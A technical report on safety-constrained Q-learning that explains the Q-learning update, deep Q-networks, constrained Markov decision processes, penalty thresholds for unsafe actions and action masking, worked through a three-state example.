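# Safety-constrained Q-learning: how penalties, action masks and cost estimates interact with learned values

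## Q-learning, unsafe actions and the ways to rule them out

Q-learning is a method of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. The agent receives numerical rewards from its environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Christopher Watkins described Q-learning in 1989, and researchers have since used it to train agents to play video games and change lanes on simulated motorways. The basic method doesn't forbid any action, so if running a red light brings more reward than stopping, a well-trained agent runs the light. Safety-constrained Q-learning modifies the method in various ways that aim to prevent such actions while keeping the agent as good as possible at the rest of its task.

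### The update

*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) describes an agent in a finite world. At each step, the agent observes the state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. It picks an action from a finite list, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Chance may affect both the reward and the new state, but the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. This setup is called a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward received s steps from now is multiplied by γ^s, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

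For every pair of state and action the agent keeps a Q-value, its estimate of the total future reward from taking that action in that state and acting well afterwards. With accurate Q-values the agent needs no further planning; it looks up the current state and takes the action with the highest number. All the learning happens in one line. Suppose the agent takes action a in state x, receives reward r and arrives in state y. It then changes one entry of its table:

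$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(y,b)\,\big]$$

The expression in square brackets is the target, the number towards which the update moves the Q-value. The first term, r, is the reward the agent has just received. The term max Q(y,b) is the highest Q-value among the actions b in the new state y. It stands in for all later rewards, and γ discounts it by one step. The learning rate α sets how far the old value moves, so at α = 0.1 it moves a tenth of the way to the target. If y ends the episode (one run from start to finish), there are no later rewards and the target is r alone.

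Because the target contains other Q-values, an error in one state's Q-values spreads to the states that lead to it. The target also uses the highest Q-value in the new state, whichever action the agent takes there. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) call the method off-policy because the Q-values describe an agent that always takes the highest-valued action, while the real agent sometimes takes another. The real agent usually follows an "ε-greedy" rule, in which it explores by taking a random action with a small probability ε, and that action may be dangerous.

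Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-values stored in a table converge to the true values with probability 1. The proof requires bounded rewards, learning rates whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. Taken literally, the last condition requires the agent to keep taking unsafe actions, such as driving off a cliff, to learn their exact values. Watkins and Dayan note in a footnote that the theorem still holds when the available actions differ from state to state. The guarantee therefore also applies to the smaller problem that remains when dangerous actions are removed from the agent's list. The result also covers the undiscounted case, γ = 1, provided every episode is certain to end.

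### What a deep Q-network adds

A table stores each Q-value separately, so what the agent learns about one state doesn't carry over to similar states. Mnih and colleagues judged this "totally impractical" for an agent that sees only the screen of an Atari game, and replaced the table with a neural network, which they called a deep Q-network. The network takes the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and has one output for each valid action (between 4 and 18, depending on the game), so a single pass gives all the Q-values of a state. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between a Q-value and its target.

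With function approximation, all states share one set of parameters, so an update made in one state also shifts the Q-values of states far from it. This sharing lets the network generalise, but it also means the convergence proof no longer applies. Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table, and Mnih and colleagues cite earlier work in which Q-learning with nonlinear networks could diverge.

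Two devices keep training stable in practice. The first is a replay buffer, which stores the agent's experiences, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Each update uses a random batch from the buffer. Mnih and colleagues kept the latest million frames and drew 32 experiences at a time. They gave three reasons for using a buffer: each experience can be used in many updates, random draws break up the strong correlation between consecutive frames, and mixing old and new behaviour damps the feedback that arises when the current Q-values determine what data is collected next. The second device is a target network, a copy of the network that is frozen between periodic updates. It supplies the Q-values used in the target, so the target does not shift with every training update. How long to freeze the copy is still an open question. In the plots of *The Role of Target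 Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026), agents with short intervals between target updates sometimes failed entirely, those with medium intervals learned quickly and then stalled, and those with long intervals learned slowly but eventually succeeded.

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) presents PQN, a deep Q-learning algorithm that needs neither a target network nor a large replay buffer. Instead, it normalises the network's internal activations and runs many copies of the environment in parallel. PQN still has shared parameters, which cause most of the problems discussed in later sections.

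In their Atari work, Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, to keep errors on a similar scale across games. They acknowledged that the agent could then not distinguish large rewards from small ones. This rule is easy to copy without thinking, but it would turn both a penalty of 1,000 for a crash and the loss of a single point into −1.

### Three things called a constraint

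Papers on safe reinforcement learning use the word "constraint" for different demands. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count seven such demands in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For agents with a finite list of actions, most of the discussion concerns three of them.

The simplest constraint is a forbidden action, such as entering a junction on red. In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) give each action in each state a score c(s,a) and permit only the actions whose score does not exceed a threshold. If the agent can compute the score, it can check the rule before it acts.

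Another kind of constraint specifies failure states that the policy must never enter, such as a robot on its side or a car touching a pedestrian. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this as a function h of the state that must stay at or below zero at every time step. The formula doesn't specify which actions to avoid, because that depends on how the environment responds to each action.

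Another method is to set a cost budget. Each step has a cost of zero or more, and the policy's expected total cost must not exceed the budget. Expected cost is an average over episodes, so individual episodes can exceed the budget. For example, a delivery robot with a budget of 0.1 collisions per trip satisfies its constraint if it hits one thing on every tenth trip.

These demands are closely related. Wachi and colleagues point out that a cost of 1 for each step in a failure state, and 0 elsewhere, turns avoiding failure into a budget problem. The expected number of visits to a failure state is never smaller than the probability of at least one visit, so an undiscounted budget of 0.05 expected visits also keeps the probability of failure at or below 5 per cent. A budget of zero rules out any positive probability of violation, because non-negative costs can average zero only if violations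 have probability zero. The choice of formulation therefore matters most when a little harm is tolerated.

When the constraint has to hold also matters. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that satisfy it throughout training from those that satisfy it only after learning has converged. An agent that learns which actions are unsafe by taking them can only belong to the second group.

### Unrecoverable states

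Forbidding only the actions that lead directly to a failure state is not enough to keep an agent from ever reaching one. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that has not yet touched a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop, even if the driver brakes at once. They call such a state irrecoverable. The term in this report is "unrecoverable state", meaning a state that is not yet a failure but from which every course of action ends in one.

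The one-step rule can permit an action that makes a later crash unavoidable. Suppose a car on a line of cells moves, at each step, as many cells as its speed. Before each move it can brake (speed falls by 1), coast (speed stays the same), or accelerate (speed rises by 1). It is travelling at speed 3, with a wall 6 cells ahead. The rule permits coasting, which takes the car to 3 cells from the wall. There, coasting or accelerating would hit the wall, so the rule permits only braking. The car brakes to speed 2 and ends up 1 cell from the wall. Now even braking would carry it into the wall, so no permitted actions remain. The mistake was coasting at 6 cells, two steps before the crash. If the car had braked from that point on, it would have moved 2 cells, then 1, and stopped 3 cells from the wall.

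Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Safe Value Functions* that a controller that only avoids the failure set one step at a time may reach a state where it can no longer avoid it. They borrow the concept of a viability kernel, the set of all states from which failure can be avoided forever. A safe policy has to stay inside the kernel, so the actions to forbid are those that leave it, which can happen well before the failure itself. How long before depends on the domain. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), a patient in a dead-end state will die whatever the treatment, but possibly only after many more steps, each with treatments still to choose from.

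The kernel is easy to find if the world is deterministic and small enough for a table. One marks the failure states, then marks every state whose actions all lead to marked states, and repeats the second step until nothing changes. Real problems rarely allow this. Thomas and colleagues assume that an engineer can say which states are failures but not which are unrecoverable, because that requires knowing how the system moves. They therefore also assume that failure follows within some fixed number of steps of entering any unrecoverable state, so an agent with an accurate model needs to look only that far ahead. In their experiments on simulated robots with continuous actions, looking ten steps ahead worked slightly better than five. When outcomes are partly random, every available action may carry some risk and zero violations may be impossible, so a cost budget becomes the natural way to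 state what is acceptable.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal setting for all this is the constrained Markov decision process, for which Wachi and colleagues cite a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It takes the ordinary process (states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function r and discount factor γ) and adds a cost function c and a budget d. The problem is to find the policy π that solves

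$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

A policy that meets the condition is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the most reward. If costs are discounted, late failures use up less of the budget. With γ = 0.99, a crash a hundred steps away counts as little more than a third of a crash now. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead adds up costs without discounting over an episode of fixed length, and the example below does the same.

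Researchers use the term "constrained Markov decision process" in different ways. Kalweit and colleagues use it for a process with a set of permitted actions in each state. This rule applies at every step and involves no expectation. Two methods described as solving a constrained Markov decision process can therefore provide quite different guarantees.

### The example used throughout

The example's payoffs come from a small decision problem in the paper by Kalweit and colleagues. That problem marks a state as unsafe, but this example prohibits an action instead. The example has three states and is deterministic, with no discounting (γ = 1). Every episode starts in state A and ends after two actions.

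| State | Action | Reward | Next | Plain Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 0 | B | 3 |
| A | right | 0 | C | 2 |
| B | cross (forbidden) | 3 | end | 3 |
| B | wait | 1 | end | 1 |
| C | the only action | 2 | end | 2 |

The last column gives the Q-values that ordinary Q-learning reaches when it ignores the prohibition. In B and C they equal the rewards, because nothing follows. In A they come from the target:

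$$Q(A,\text{left}) = 0 + \max(3, 1) = 3, \qquad Q(A,\text{right}) = 0 + 2 = 2$$

The unconstrained agent therefore goes left, crosses and collects 3.

The reward of 3 reaches A over repeated trips. Suppose every Q-value starts at 0, α is one half, and the agent makes three trips, each time going left and then crossing. On the first trip, the Q-value of "left" stays at 0 because B's entries are still 0, and that of "cross" rises to 1.5. After the second trip the values are 0.75 and 2.25, and after the third they are 1.5 and 2.625. The value of "left" lags behind that of "cross" and climbs towards the same limit. The update does not account for the fact that the reward comes from a forbidden action.

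An agent that may never cross can get 1 by going left and waiting, or 2 by going right, so its best choice is to go right. The constraint reduces the best achievable reward by 1. In the corresponding constrained Markov decision process, "cross" has a cost of 1, every other action has a cost of 0, and the budget is zero. With a budget of 0.1, the agent could go left and cross in one episode out of ten, go right in the others, and average a reward of 2.1.

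B is recoverable because "wait" is always available. Without "wait", every sequence of actions from B would end in a violation, so the prohibition would have to apply one step earlier, to "left" in A.

### Three ways to keep the agent from crossing

A penalty is an amount subtracted from the reward when something unsafe happens, and the Q-learning algorithm itself stays the same. A mask is a rule that specifies which actions the agent may take in each state. It can restrict both the agent's choices and the maximum inside the Q-learning target. A cost value is an estimate of future harm that the agent must keep within a limit. It is learned like a Q-value, but from a cost signal instead of the reward.

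With three states and exact values, a penalty, a mask or a cost limit can each send the agent right. The methods differ in what someone must know beforehand: how large the penalty has to be, which actions to mask, or how much cost is acceptable. They also differ in their effects on a neural network, where a heavy penalty in one state can disturb the Q-values of others and a masked action may keep a Q-value that no experience corrects. The hardest problem is estimation error. An agent that limits its estimated cost is only as safe as the estimate is accurate, and an agent that searches for the most rewarding action under the limit may tend to find actions whose cost it has underestimated. Researchers have tried to counter this with deliberately cautious estimates, but whether these are enough has to be tested by experiment.

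## The case for a penalty in the reward

The simplest way to discourage an unsafe action is to subtract a penalty p from the reward and leave the rest of Q-learning alone. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this method as a baseline for a more elaborate one, in tasks with continuous actions. The baseline is an ordinary learner that loses a fixed amount of reward, 1 in one version and 1,000 in the other, whenever the next state lies outside the safe set. Designers often pick the number by this kind of guesswork. Defenders of penalties reply that above some finite threshold, the best policy for the penalised reward is safe and collects as much of the original reward as any safe policy can.

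*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a broader argument for working through the reward alone. A separate cost function can be as hard to design as the reward, and the agent then needs a new learning objective to handle both. The paper also appeals to the "reward hypothesis" in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. On this view, if an agent runs red lights to save time, its reward is badly specified and needs fixing.

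### The example under a penalty

In the three-state example, crossing pays 3, so with a penalty its Q-value in B becomes 3 − p. Waiting is still worth 1 and going right from A is still worth 2. The value of going left follows from the target:

$$Q(A,\text{left}) = \max(3-p,\; 1)$$

| Penalty | Q(B, cross) | Q(A, left) | Q(A, right) | Choice in A | Choice in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | left | cross |
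| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | right | cross |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | right | wait |
| 1,000 | −997 | 1 | 2 | right | wait |

Any penalty above 1 makes the agent avoid B when it starts in A. If it starts in B, or a random exploratory move takes it there, it still crosses unless the penalty is above 2. The thresholds differ because the agent can safely get 2 from A by going right, but only 1 from B by waiting. A designer who set the penalty at 1.5 and tested the trained agent only from A would see no violations.

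Raising the penalty from 2.5 to 1,000 changes only the Q-value of crossing. The value of going left stays at 1, which is what the agent gets by going left and waiting, because the maximum in the target doesn't depend on the value of crossing once waiting is better.

The agent learns about the penalty only by incurring it. Suppose every Q-value starts at 0, the learning rate is one half, and the agent starts in B and crosses first. With a penalty of 2.5, crossing yields a net reward of 0.5, so its Q-value rises to 0.25. This is higher than the untested 0 for waiting, so the agent keeps crossing until exploration makes it try waiting. With a penalty of 1,000, one crossing lowers the Q-value to −498.5, and the agent never again chooses to cross deliberately. A penalty well above the threshold can therefore prevent some violations during training, but with ε = 0.1 and two actions, random moves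 make the agent cross on 5 per cent of its visits to B, whatever the penalty.

### Why a finite penalty is enough

Massiani and colleagues prove the general result for deterministic environments with bounded rewards. The agent receives the penalty once, on failure, and the episode then effectively ends. A state is unsafe if it is a failure or unrecoverable, and safe otherwise. They assume that a single number T bounds the time to failure from every unsafe state.

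Let V_p(x) be the most an agent can collect from state x when failure costs p, and let V(x) be the most it can collect from a safe state x without ever failing. A penalty does its job if stepping out of the safe region is always worse than staying inside it:

$$r_{\text{out}} + \gamma \sup_{\text{unsafe}} V_p \;<\; r_{\text{in}} + \gamma \inf_{\text{safe}} V$$

Here r_out is the largest reward for any action that leads to an unsafe state, and r_in is the smallest reward for any action that leads to a safe one. The left side is the best possible outcome after a step into an unsafe state, and the right side is the worst outcome a careful agent could face after a safe step. If the inequality holds, no optimal policy leaves the safe region.

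A large penalty can always make it hold. From an unsafe state the agent fails within T steps whatever it does. Before the penalty it collects at most T + 1 rewards, each no larger than R, the largest reward available in unsafe states. The penalty then arrives with a discount of at worst γ^T, so

$$\sup_{\text{unsafe}} V_p \;\le\; R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} \;-\; p\,\gamma^{T}$$

Raising p pushes this bound down without limit. Putting it into the first inequality and solving for p gives the threshold:

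$$p^{*} = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[\,R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{r_{\text{out}}-r_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - \inf_{\text{safe}} V\,\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is what the agent can still earn between the point where failure becomes unavoidable and the failure itself. The second is the immediate gain from taking the unsafe action instead of a safe one. It is divided by γ because the agent collects that gain one step before it enters the unsafe state. The third subtracts the value of the worst safe state, so the threshold rises as that value falls. The factor outside the brackets compensates for discounting, which shrinks a penalty to γ^T of its size when it comes T steps after the decision that caused it.

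Once the penalty p exceeds the threshold p*, raising it further does not change the values of safe states. The optimal policy is then safe and never incurs the penalty, so these values equal V and no longer depend on p. Massiani and colleagues show that, with no tolerance for failure, the constrained problem is equivalent to an ordinary one restricted to the safe states and the actions that stay among them. A designer who can't compute p* can therefore choose a penalty that is certain to exceed it. This holds for exact values. With a neural network, values inside and outside the safe region are no longer independent, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still works in that case.

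The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but it can be larger than necessary. If crossing is the step into failure in the three-state example and γ approaches 1, then T = 0, R = 0, r_out = 3 (for crossing), r_in = 0 (for moving left or right), and the worst safe state is the end of the episode, worth 0. The formula gives a penalty of 3, but any penalty above 2 is enough. The formula overshoots because it compares the best unsafe reward anywhere with the worst safe outcome anywhere, even though the agent never has to choose between them in the same state.

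How much penalty a task needs depends heavily on which states earn the ordinary rewards. Massiani and colleagues computed exact values for a simplified satellite on a grid of 401 by 301 states, with γ = 0.6. The satellite fails by crashing or by drifting out of radio range. When it earned 1 at its target and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty was enough, because a satellite that was bound to fail could earn no reward before failing. They then rewarded it for being near the right altitude regardless of its speed. Satellites moving too fast to save could now earn rewards, so the necessary penalty rose to 111. A third reward function gave negative rewards for high speed and for using the thruster, which made some safe states unattractive, and it needed a penalty of 136. These penalties are much larger than rewards of 1 because, at γ = 0.6, a penalty nine steps away loses 99 per cent of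 its weight. Keeping positive rewards out of states that lead to failure, and negative rewards out of safe states, can reduce the penalty needed, as far as those states are known.

### Discounting and the time to failure

Thomas and colleagues derive a simpler bound that needs only the range of rewards, the discount factor and a time limit. In their version the agent doesn't pay once. After a failure it stays in the failure state and loses C at every step from then on, so the total, discounted to the moment of failure, is C/(1 − γ). Let H be the longest possible time between an unsafe action and the failure it causes. An agent that takes the unsafe action gets at most r_max for H steps and −C ever after. One that stays safe gets at least r_min forever. Summed with discounting, both totals carry a factor 1/(1 − γ), which cancels, so the safe choice wins if

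$$r_{\max} - \gamma^{H}\,(r_{\max} + C) \;<\; r_{\min}
\qquad\text{or}\qquad
C \;>\; \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound works out as follows:

| Discount factor γ | Steps to failure H | C at every step | Total at the moment of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.65 | 65.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 193 | 1,930 |

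The last column makes the bound comparable with a one-off penalty. For γ = 0.99 and failure ten steps after the unsafe action, the formula of Massiani and colleagues gives 11.6 if the worst safe state is worth 0. The two results agree closely, and they differ by exactly 1 because that formula still allows a reward in the failure state itself. A value of 0.11 copied from a set-up where the penalty repeats will be about a hundred times too small in an environment where it is applied only once.

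A short-sighted agent needs a far larger penalty, and the table shows that this effect compounds with the time to failure. Raising the discount factor lowers the required penalty, but raising it too far can increase it again. In another example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf can move left, move right or stand still. It loses reward at a rate of 1 while on the shelf, gains reward at a rate of 1 while falling, and breaks when it hits the floor. The example uses continuous time, so a time constant τ replaces γ, and a larger τ means a more far-sighted robot. For a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and a fall lasting 1 unit of time, their formula gives a penalty threshold of about 27 at τ = 0.25, 4.4 at τ = 1 and 5.4 at τ = 10. The threshold rises again because a very far-sighted robot gives more weight to the losses along the whole shelf, which makes falling more attractive.

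The threshold also depends on the time to failure. With τ = 1, a fall three times as long raises it from 4.4 to 39. A slower failure calls for a harsher penalty because the agent has more time to collect reward before the penalty arrives, and the penalty is discounted more. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one. In the car example from the previous section, this would mean applying the penalty when the car becomes too fast to stop, if that point can be identified. They also note that the threshold rises if the episode continues after a failure, because the agent can keep collecting reward.

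Thomas and colleagues used their bound in an algorithm that tracks the smallest and largest rewards seen so far and recomputes C from them. They tested it on four simulated robots, where failure meant falling over or, for one of them, hitting its head on the ground. The algorithm earned at least as much reward as several safe-learning methods, with a fraction of their violations. These results can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because the robots had continuous actions and the algorithm also learned a model of the environment to look ahead. A more direct test varied C by hand within the same algorithm. Larger values led to substantially fewer violations during training but slower growth in reward. In exact computation, a penalty above the threshold has no such drawback, so the slowdown comes from learning, which the theorem doesn't cover.

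### When outcomes are uncertain

So far we have assumed that a careful agent can avoid failure with certainty. If failure is partly random, a penalty lowers each action's expected return in proportion to its probability of failure, so it lowers the returns of two actions with nearly equal probabilities by nearly the same amount. A designer might want to allow only actions with a failure probability below 5 per cent. But if an action at 5.1 per cent has an expected return 1 higher before the penalty than an action at 4.9 per cent, it remains the better choice until the penalty reaches 500.

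This problem invalidates the extension to stochastic environments that Thomas and colleagues outline, without experiments, in an appendix. They call an action acceptable if some policy can then keep the probability of failure below a limit u. They assume that any unacceptable action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their final formula for C divides by qγ^H − u. But they also note that q can't exceed u, so the divisor is negative for any γ below 1. With non-negative rewards, no non-negative C then satisfies the inequality they started from. Their bound for deterministic environments is unaffected.

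Nangue Tasse and colleagues deal with chance by changing the aim. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of failure as small as possible from every state, and look for a penalty that guarantees this for any task rewards within a known range. Their setting has no discounting. Every episode ends either in a safe final state or in a failure, and a fixed negative reward replaces whatever the agent would otherwise get on failing. They call it the minmax penalty:

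$$\bar r = \min\left\{\, r_{\min},\;\; (r_{\min}-r_{\max})\,\frac{D}{\kappa} \,\right\}$$

D is the diameter of the environment, the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end it. κ is its controllability. For any two policies, there is a state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and κ is the smallest such difference over all pairs. Read literally, this gives zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, so the definition only makes sense for pairs that differ in safety. In a deterministic environment κ is 1. As outcomes depend more on chance and less on the agent's actions, κ falls towards 0 and the penalty grows without limit.

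The ratio compares an unsafe policy's possible gain with its added risk. Such a policy can earn at most about (r_max − r_min)·D more in ordinary rewards than the safest one, but from some state its failure probability is higher by at least κ. The penalty must be large enough that the expected loss from this extra probability exceeds the whole gain. Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four states in which every step gives a reward of −1 and the unsafe state is closer than the goal, so an agent with too small a penalty deliberately fails to avoid further negative rewards. The chain has a noise setting n, and κ is |1 − 2n| wherever that isn't zero. At n = 0.4, κ is 0.2, so the controllability term alone multiplies the penalty by five.

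According to their theorem, any failure reward below the minmax penalty makes every optimal policy safe, and any failure reward above it makes the optimal policy unsafe. The second claim is too strong. In the three-state example, rewards run from 0 to 3, episodes last two steps and κ is 1, so the minmax penalty is −6. But replacing the reward for crossing with 0 is enough to make the agent go right from A and wait in B. Their plots for the chain also include noise levels at which a smaller penalty, calculated without D, still gave safe policies. The minmax penalty is better understood as sufficient for every task in the range, though it may be far larger than a particular task requires.

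Computing κ and D requires evaluating every policy, so in practice the agent estimates the penalty as it learns. It records the lowest and highest state values it has seen and uses the lowest minus the highest as its reward for failing, which sets κ to 1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that the estimate corrects itself in a stochastic environment, because accidental failures lower the agent's value estimates, which increases the penalty.

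They tested this with tabular Q-learning on a small grid with a goal, a wall and a square of lava. The agent earned 1 at the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and a random action replaced the chosen one on a quarter of its moves. They compared fixed failure rewards from −5 to 0 with the learned penalty, averaging over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes. Agents with small penalties ended up in the lava, and those with large penalties took longer to converge. The learned penalty gave a good balance between safety and speed of convergence. When they raised the share of random moves, the agent learned a larger penalty but also failed more often, since it started next to the lava.

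Nangue Tasse and colleagues also added the learned penalty to a policy-gradient method with continuous actions, in a task where a simulated robot drives to a goal among hazards. The modified method failed far less often than the original or two algorithms that limit a separate cost, both with a budget of zero. It also earned less reward, partly because the reward favoured driving straight towards the goal. These results come from only one family of tasks, in which any collision ended the episode. The researchers say their method covers only failures that end the episode and doesn't distinguish a broken vase from an injured child.

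### Budgets and unavoidable risk

A fixed penalty works badly when the designer is willing to accept some harm. Massiani and colleagues show this with a single choice between staying put, which gives a reward of 0, and a risky action, which gives a reward of 1 and leads to failure one step later. The discount factor is 0.1, so the failure has a discounted cost of 0.1. With a budget of 0.01, the best policy takes the risky action one time in ten. Under a penalty p the risky action is worth 1 − 0.1p, so the agent always takes it when p is below 10 and never when p is above 10. At exactly 10 both actions are worth 0, so every policy is optimal, including the right one and one that fails every time.

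The same thing happens in the three-state example with a budget of 0.1 crossings per episode. The best policy crosses in one episode out of ten. A penalty below 1 makes the agent cross every time, and a penalty above 1 makes it never cross. At exactly 1, the Q-values don't determine how often the agent should cross. Algorithms that use a multiplier to adjust the penalty during training are designed to address this.

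The shape of the penalty also affects how large its weight must be. *CSPO* (2026) considers penalties on the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds its budget. A smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, typically enforces the budget exactly only as its weight goes to infinity, but a finite weight can be enough for certain penalties with a kink at the budget. Suppose the budget is zero and an agent in the three-state example crosses in a fraction x of episodes and goes right in the others, so that its average reward is 2 + x. If the designer subtracts wx², the best x is 1/(2w), and even a weight of 50 leaves the agent crossing in 1 per cent of episodes. If the designer subtracts wx, the best x is zero for any weight above 1. The penalties in the theorems above are of this second kind, because they subtract the full amount each time the agent fails.

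Randomised policies cause another problem. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that choose at random, giving more probability to actions with higher Q-values but never ruling one out. For such an agent, no finite penalty reproduces the constrained problem exactly, but a large enough penalty pushes the probability of every unsafe action below any chosen level. With the usual exponential weighting and a temperature of 1, the probability of crossing from B is 1/(1 + e^(p−2)), which is about 5 per cent at a penalty of 5 and about 0.005 per cent at 12. Above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is also the right one, so the designer can train the random policy and deploy its most likely actions. Random choice during training also helped on a grid beside a cliff, where it moved the most likely path away from the edge and left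 room for slips. Ordinary Q-learning is known to learn the shorter path along the edge.

In some environments, every policy carries some risk. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models under a limit on worst-case cost, lets its penalty grow without bound. Its guarantee holds only if at least one policy satisfies the limit. If every policy violates it, all their values go to minus infinity as the penalty grows and can't be used to compare the policies. The paper suggests basing the limit on the costs of correct answers from a model trained to imitate examples, which ensures that the limit is achievable.

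A finite penalty still ranks policies in such an environment, but it may not rank them as the designer wants. If one action has a 4 per cent risk of failure and a reward of 1, and another has a 5 per cent risk and a reward of 10, a penalty above 900 makes the agent choose the first. This is correct by Nangue Tasse and colleagues' definition, since the first action minimises risk. But a designer who would accept a 5 per cent risk loses nine tenths of the reward to reduce the risk by one percentage point. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm performance in this situation and recommend a limit on risk instead. That seems right unless failure is so bad that any reduction in risk justifies the lost reward.

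### Rewards without a known ceiling

All the thresholds above depend on a bound on the rewards. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) examines what happens without one. In a small simulated world, a neural network can bring water to a thirsty person for a reward of 3 or continue its own task for a reward that may grow. Neglecting the person incurs a penalty of c, so the network does better by neglecting them once the reward for its own task exceeds 3 + c. Balogh checked penalties of 1, 3, 10, 100 and 1,000 and found the switch at own-task rewards of 4, 6, 13, 103 and 1,003 respectively.

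If the values of all actions can vary independently and have no upper limit, no fixed, finite penalty on forbidden actions can guarantee that the agent avoids them. If the values all lie between −M and M, a penalty guarantees this exactly when it is larger than 2M, because a forbidden action might be worth M while the only permitted one is worth −M. With a penalty of 2M, the two can tie.

This is compatible with the theorem of Massiani and colleagues, who fix the rewards first and then look for a penalty. The disagreement is over whether a designer can know the range of rewards in advance, which is usually possible for a video game with a published scoring system but may well not be for an agent that trades on a market. Methods that recompute the penalty from observed rewards, like those of Thomas and colleagues and of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, partly answer the objection. But they adjust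 the penalty only after the agent has received a larger reward, so if a forbidden action suddenly becomes much more rewarding, the agent may have to take it at least once before the penalty is large enough. Balogh also proves that any rule that leaves the values of permitted actions unchanged and must hold for all possible values has to set the value of every forbidden action to minus infinity, which has the same effect as removing those actions from the agent's options.

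## The case for removing forbidden actions from the update

To remove an action, a designer needs a rule for when it is forbidden, but not an estimate of how large the rewards might become. Designers often have such a rule already. For example, software can check whether a traffic light is red before the car moves. An agent that learns from penalties has to break the rule to discover it, which is wasteful when people already know it. Another reason for masking is that a Q-value estimates the future reward of an agent that acts well afterwards, so it shouldn't count rewards from actions the agent is never allowed to take. Kalweit and colleagues therefore apply the mask both when the agent acts and when it computes targets.

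### The masked target

Let M(y) be the set of actions that the mask permits in state y. If there are several rules, M(y) contains only the actions that satisfy all of them. An agent that obeys the mask from y onwards can collect at most the value of its best permitted action there:

$$V_M(y) = \max_{b \in M(y)} Q_M(y,b)$$

The value of taking action a in state x and obeying the mask afterwards is then

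$$Q_M(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma\, V_M(y)\,\big]$$

where the expectation averages over the possible rewards and next states. The agent doesn't know their probabilities, but each step gives it one sample of the expression in brackets, and it can move its estimate part of the way towards that sample:

$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{b \in M(y)} Q(y,b)\,\big]$$

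This is the ordinary update with a shorter list of actions under the maximum. The expression in brackets is the masked target.

As long as the set of permitted actions M(y) depends only on the state y, removing forbidden actions from the update is ordinary Q-learning on a problem with fewer actions, so Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem applies. The agent has to try every permitted action infinitely often, but it never has to try a forbidden one.

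Constrained DQN is the version for neural networks. It trains like an ordinary deep Q-network, except that it takes the maximum in the target over only the actions the mask permits in the next state. It also moves the target network a small way towards the main one at every training step, instead of freezing it between copies. When the agent acts, it takes the permitted action with the highest Q-value. Because the algorithm needs the mask for old experiences as well as the current state, the replay buffer has to store either the mask or everything the rule depends on, such as the colour of the light.

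The method can also learn from recordings of agents that broke the rules. When Q-values are stored in a table, a recorded crossing on red changes only the entry for crossing on red, and no target uses that entry. Kalweit and colleagues trained their lane-changing agents entirely from recorded data.

### The example under a mask

Suppose the agent in the three-state example trains without any restriction, and the designer adds the mask afterwards. This is choice-only masking. In A, the agent goes left because its learned values are 3 for left and 2 for right. In B, the mask blocks crossing, so the agent waits and earns 1. It never breaks the rule, but it would have earned 2 by going right. The mask blocks nothing in A, so the agent still relies on the value of 3 there, even though it can only earn that reward by crossing in B. Kalweit and colleagues use this payoff pattern to prove that choice-only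 masking can miss the best safe policy.

With the masked target, only "wait" counts in B:

$$Q(A,\text{left}) = 0 + \max_{b \in \{\text{wait}\}} Q(B,b) = 1, \qquad Q(A,\text{right}) = 2$$

The agent goes right and earns 2.

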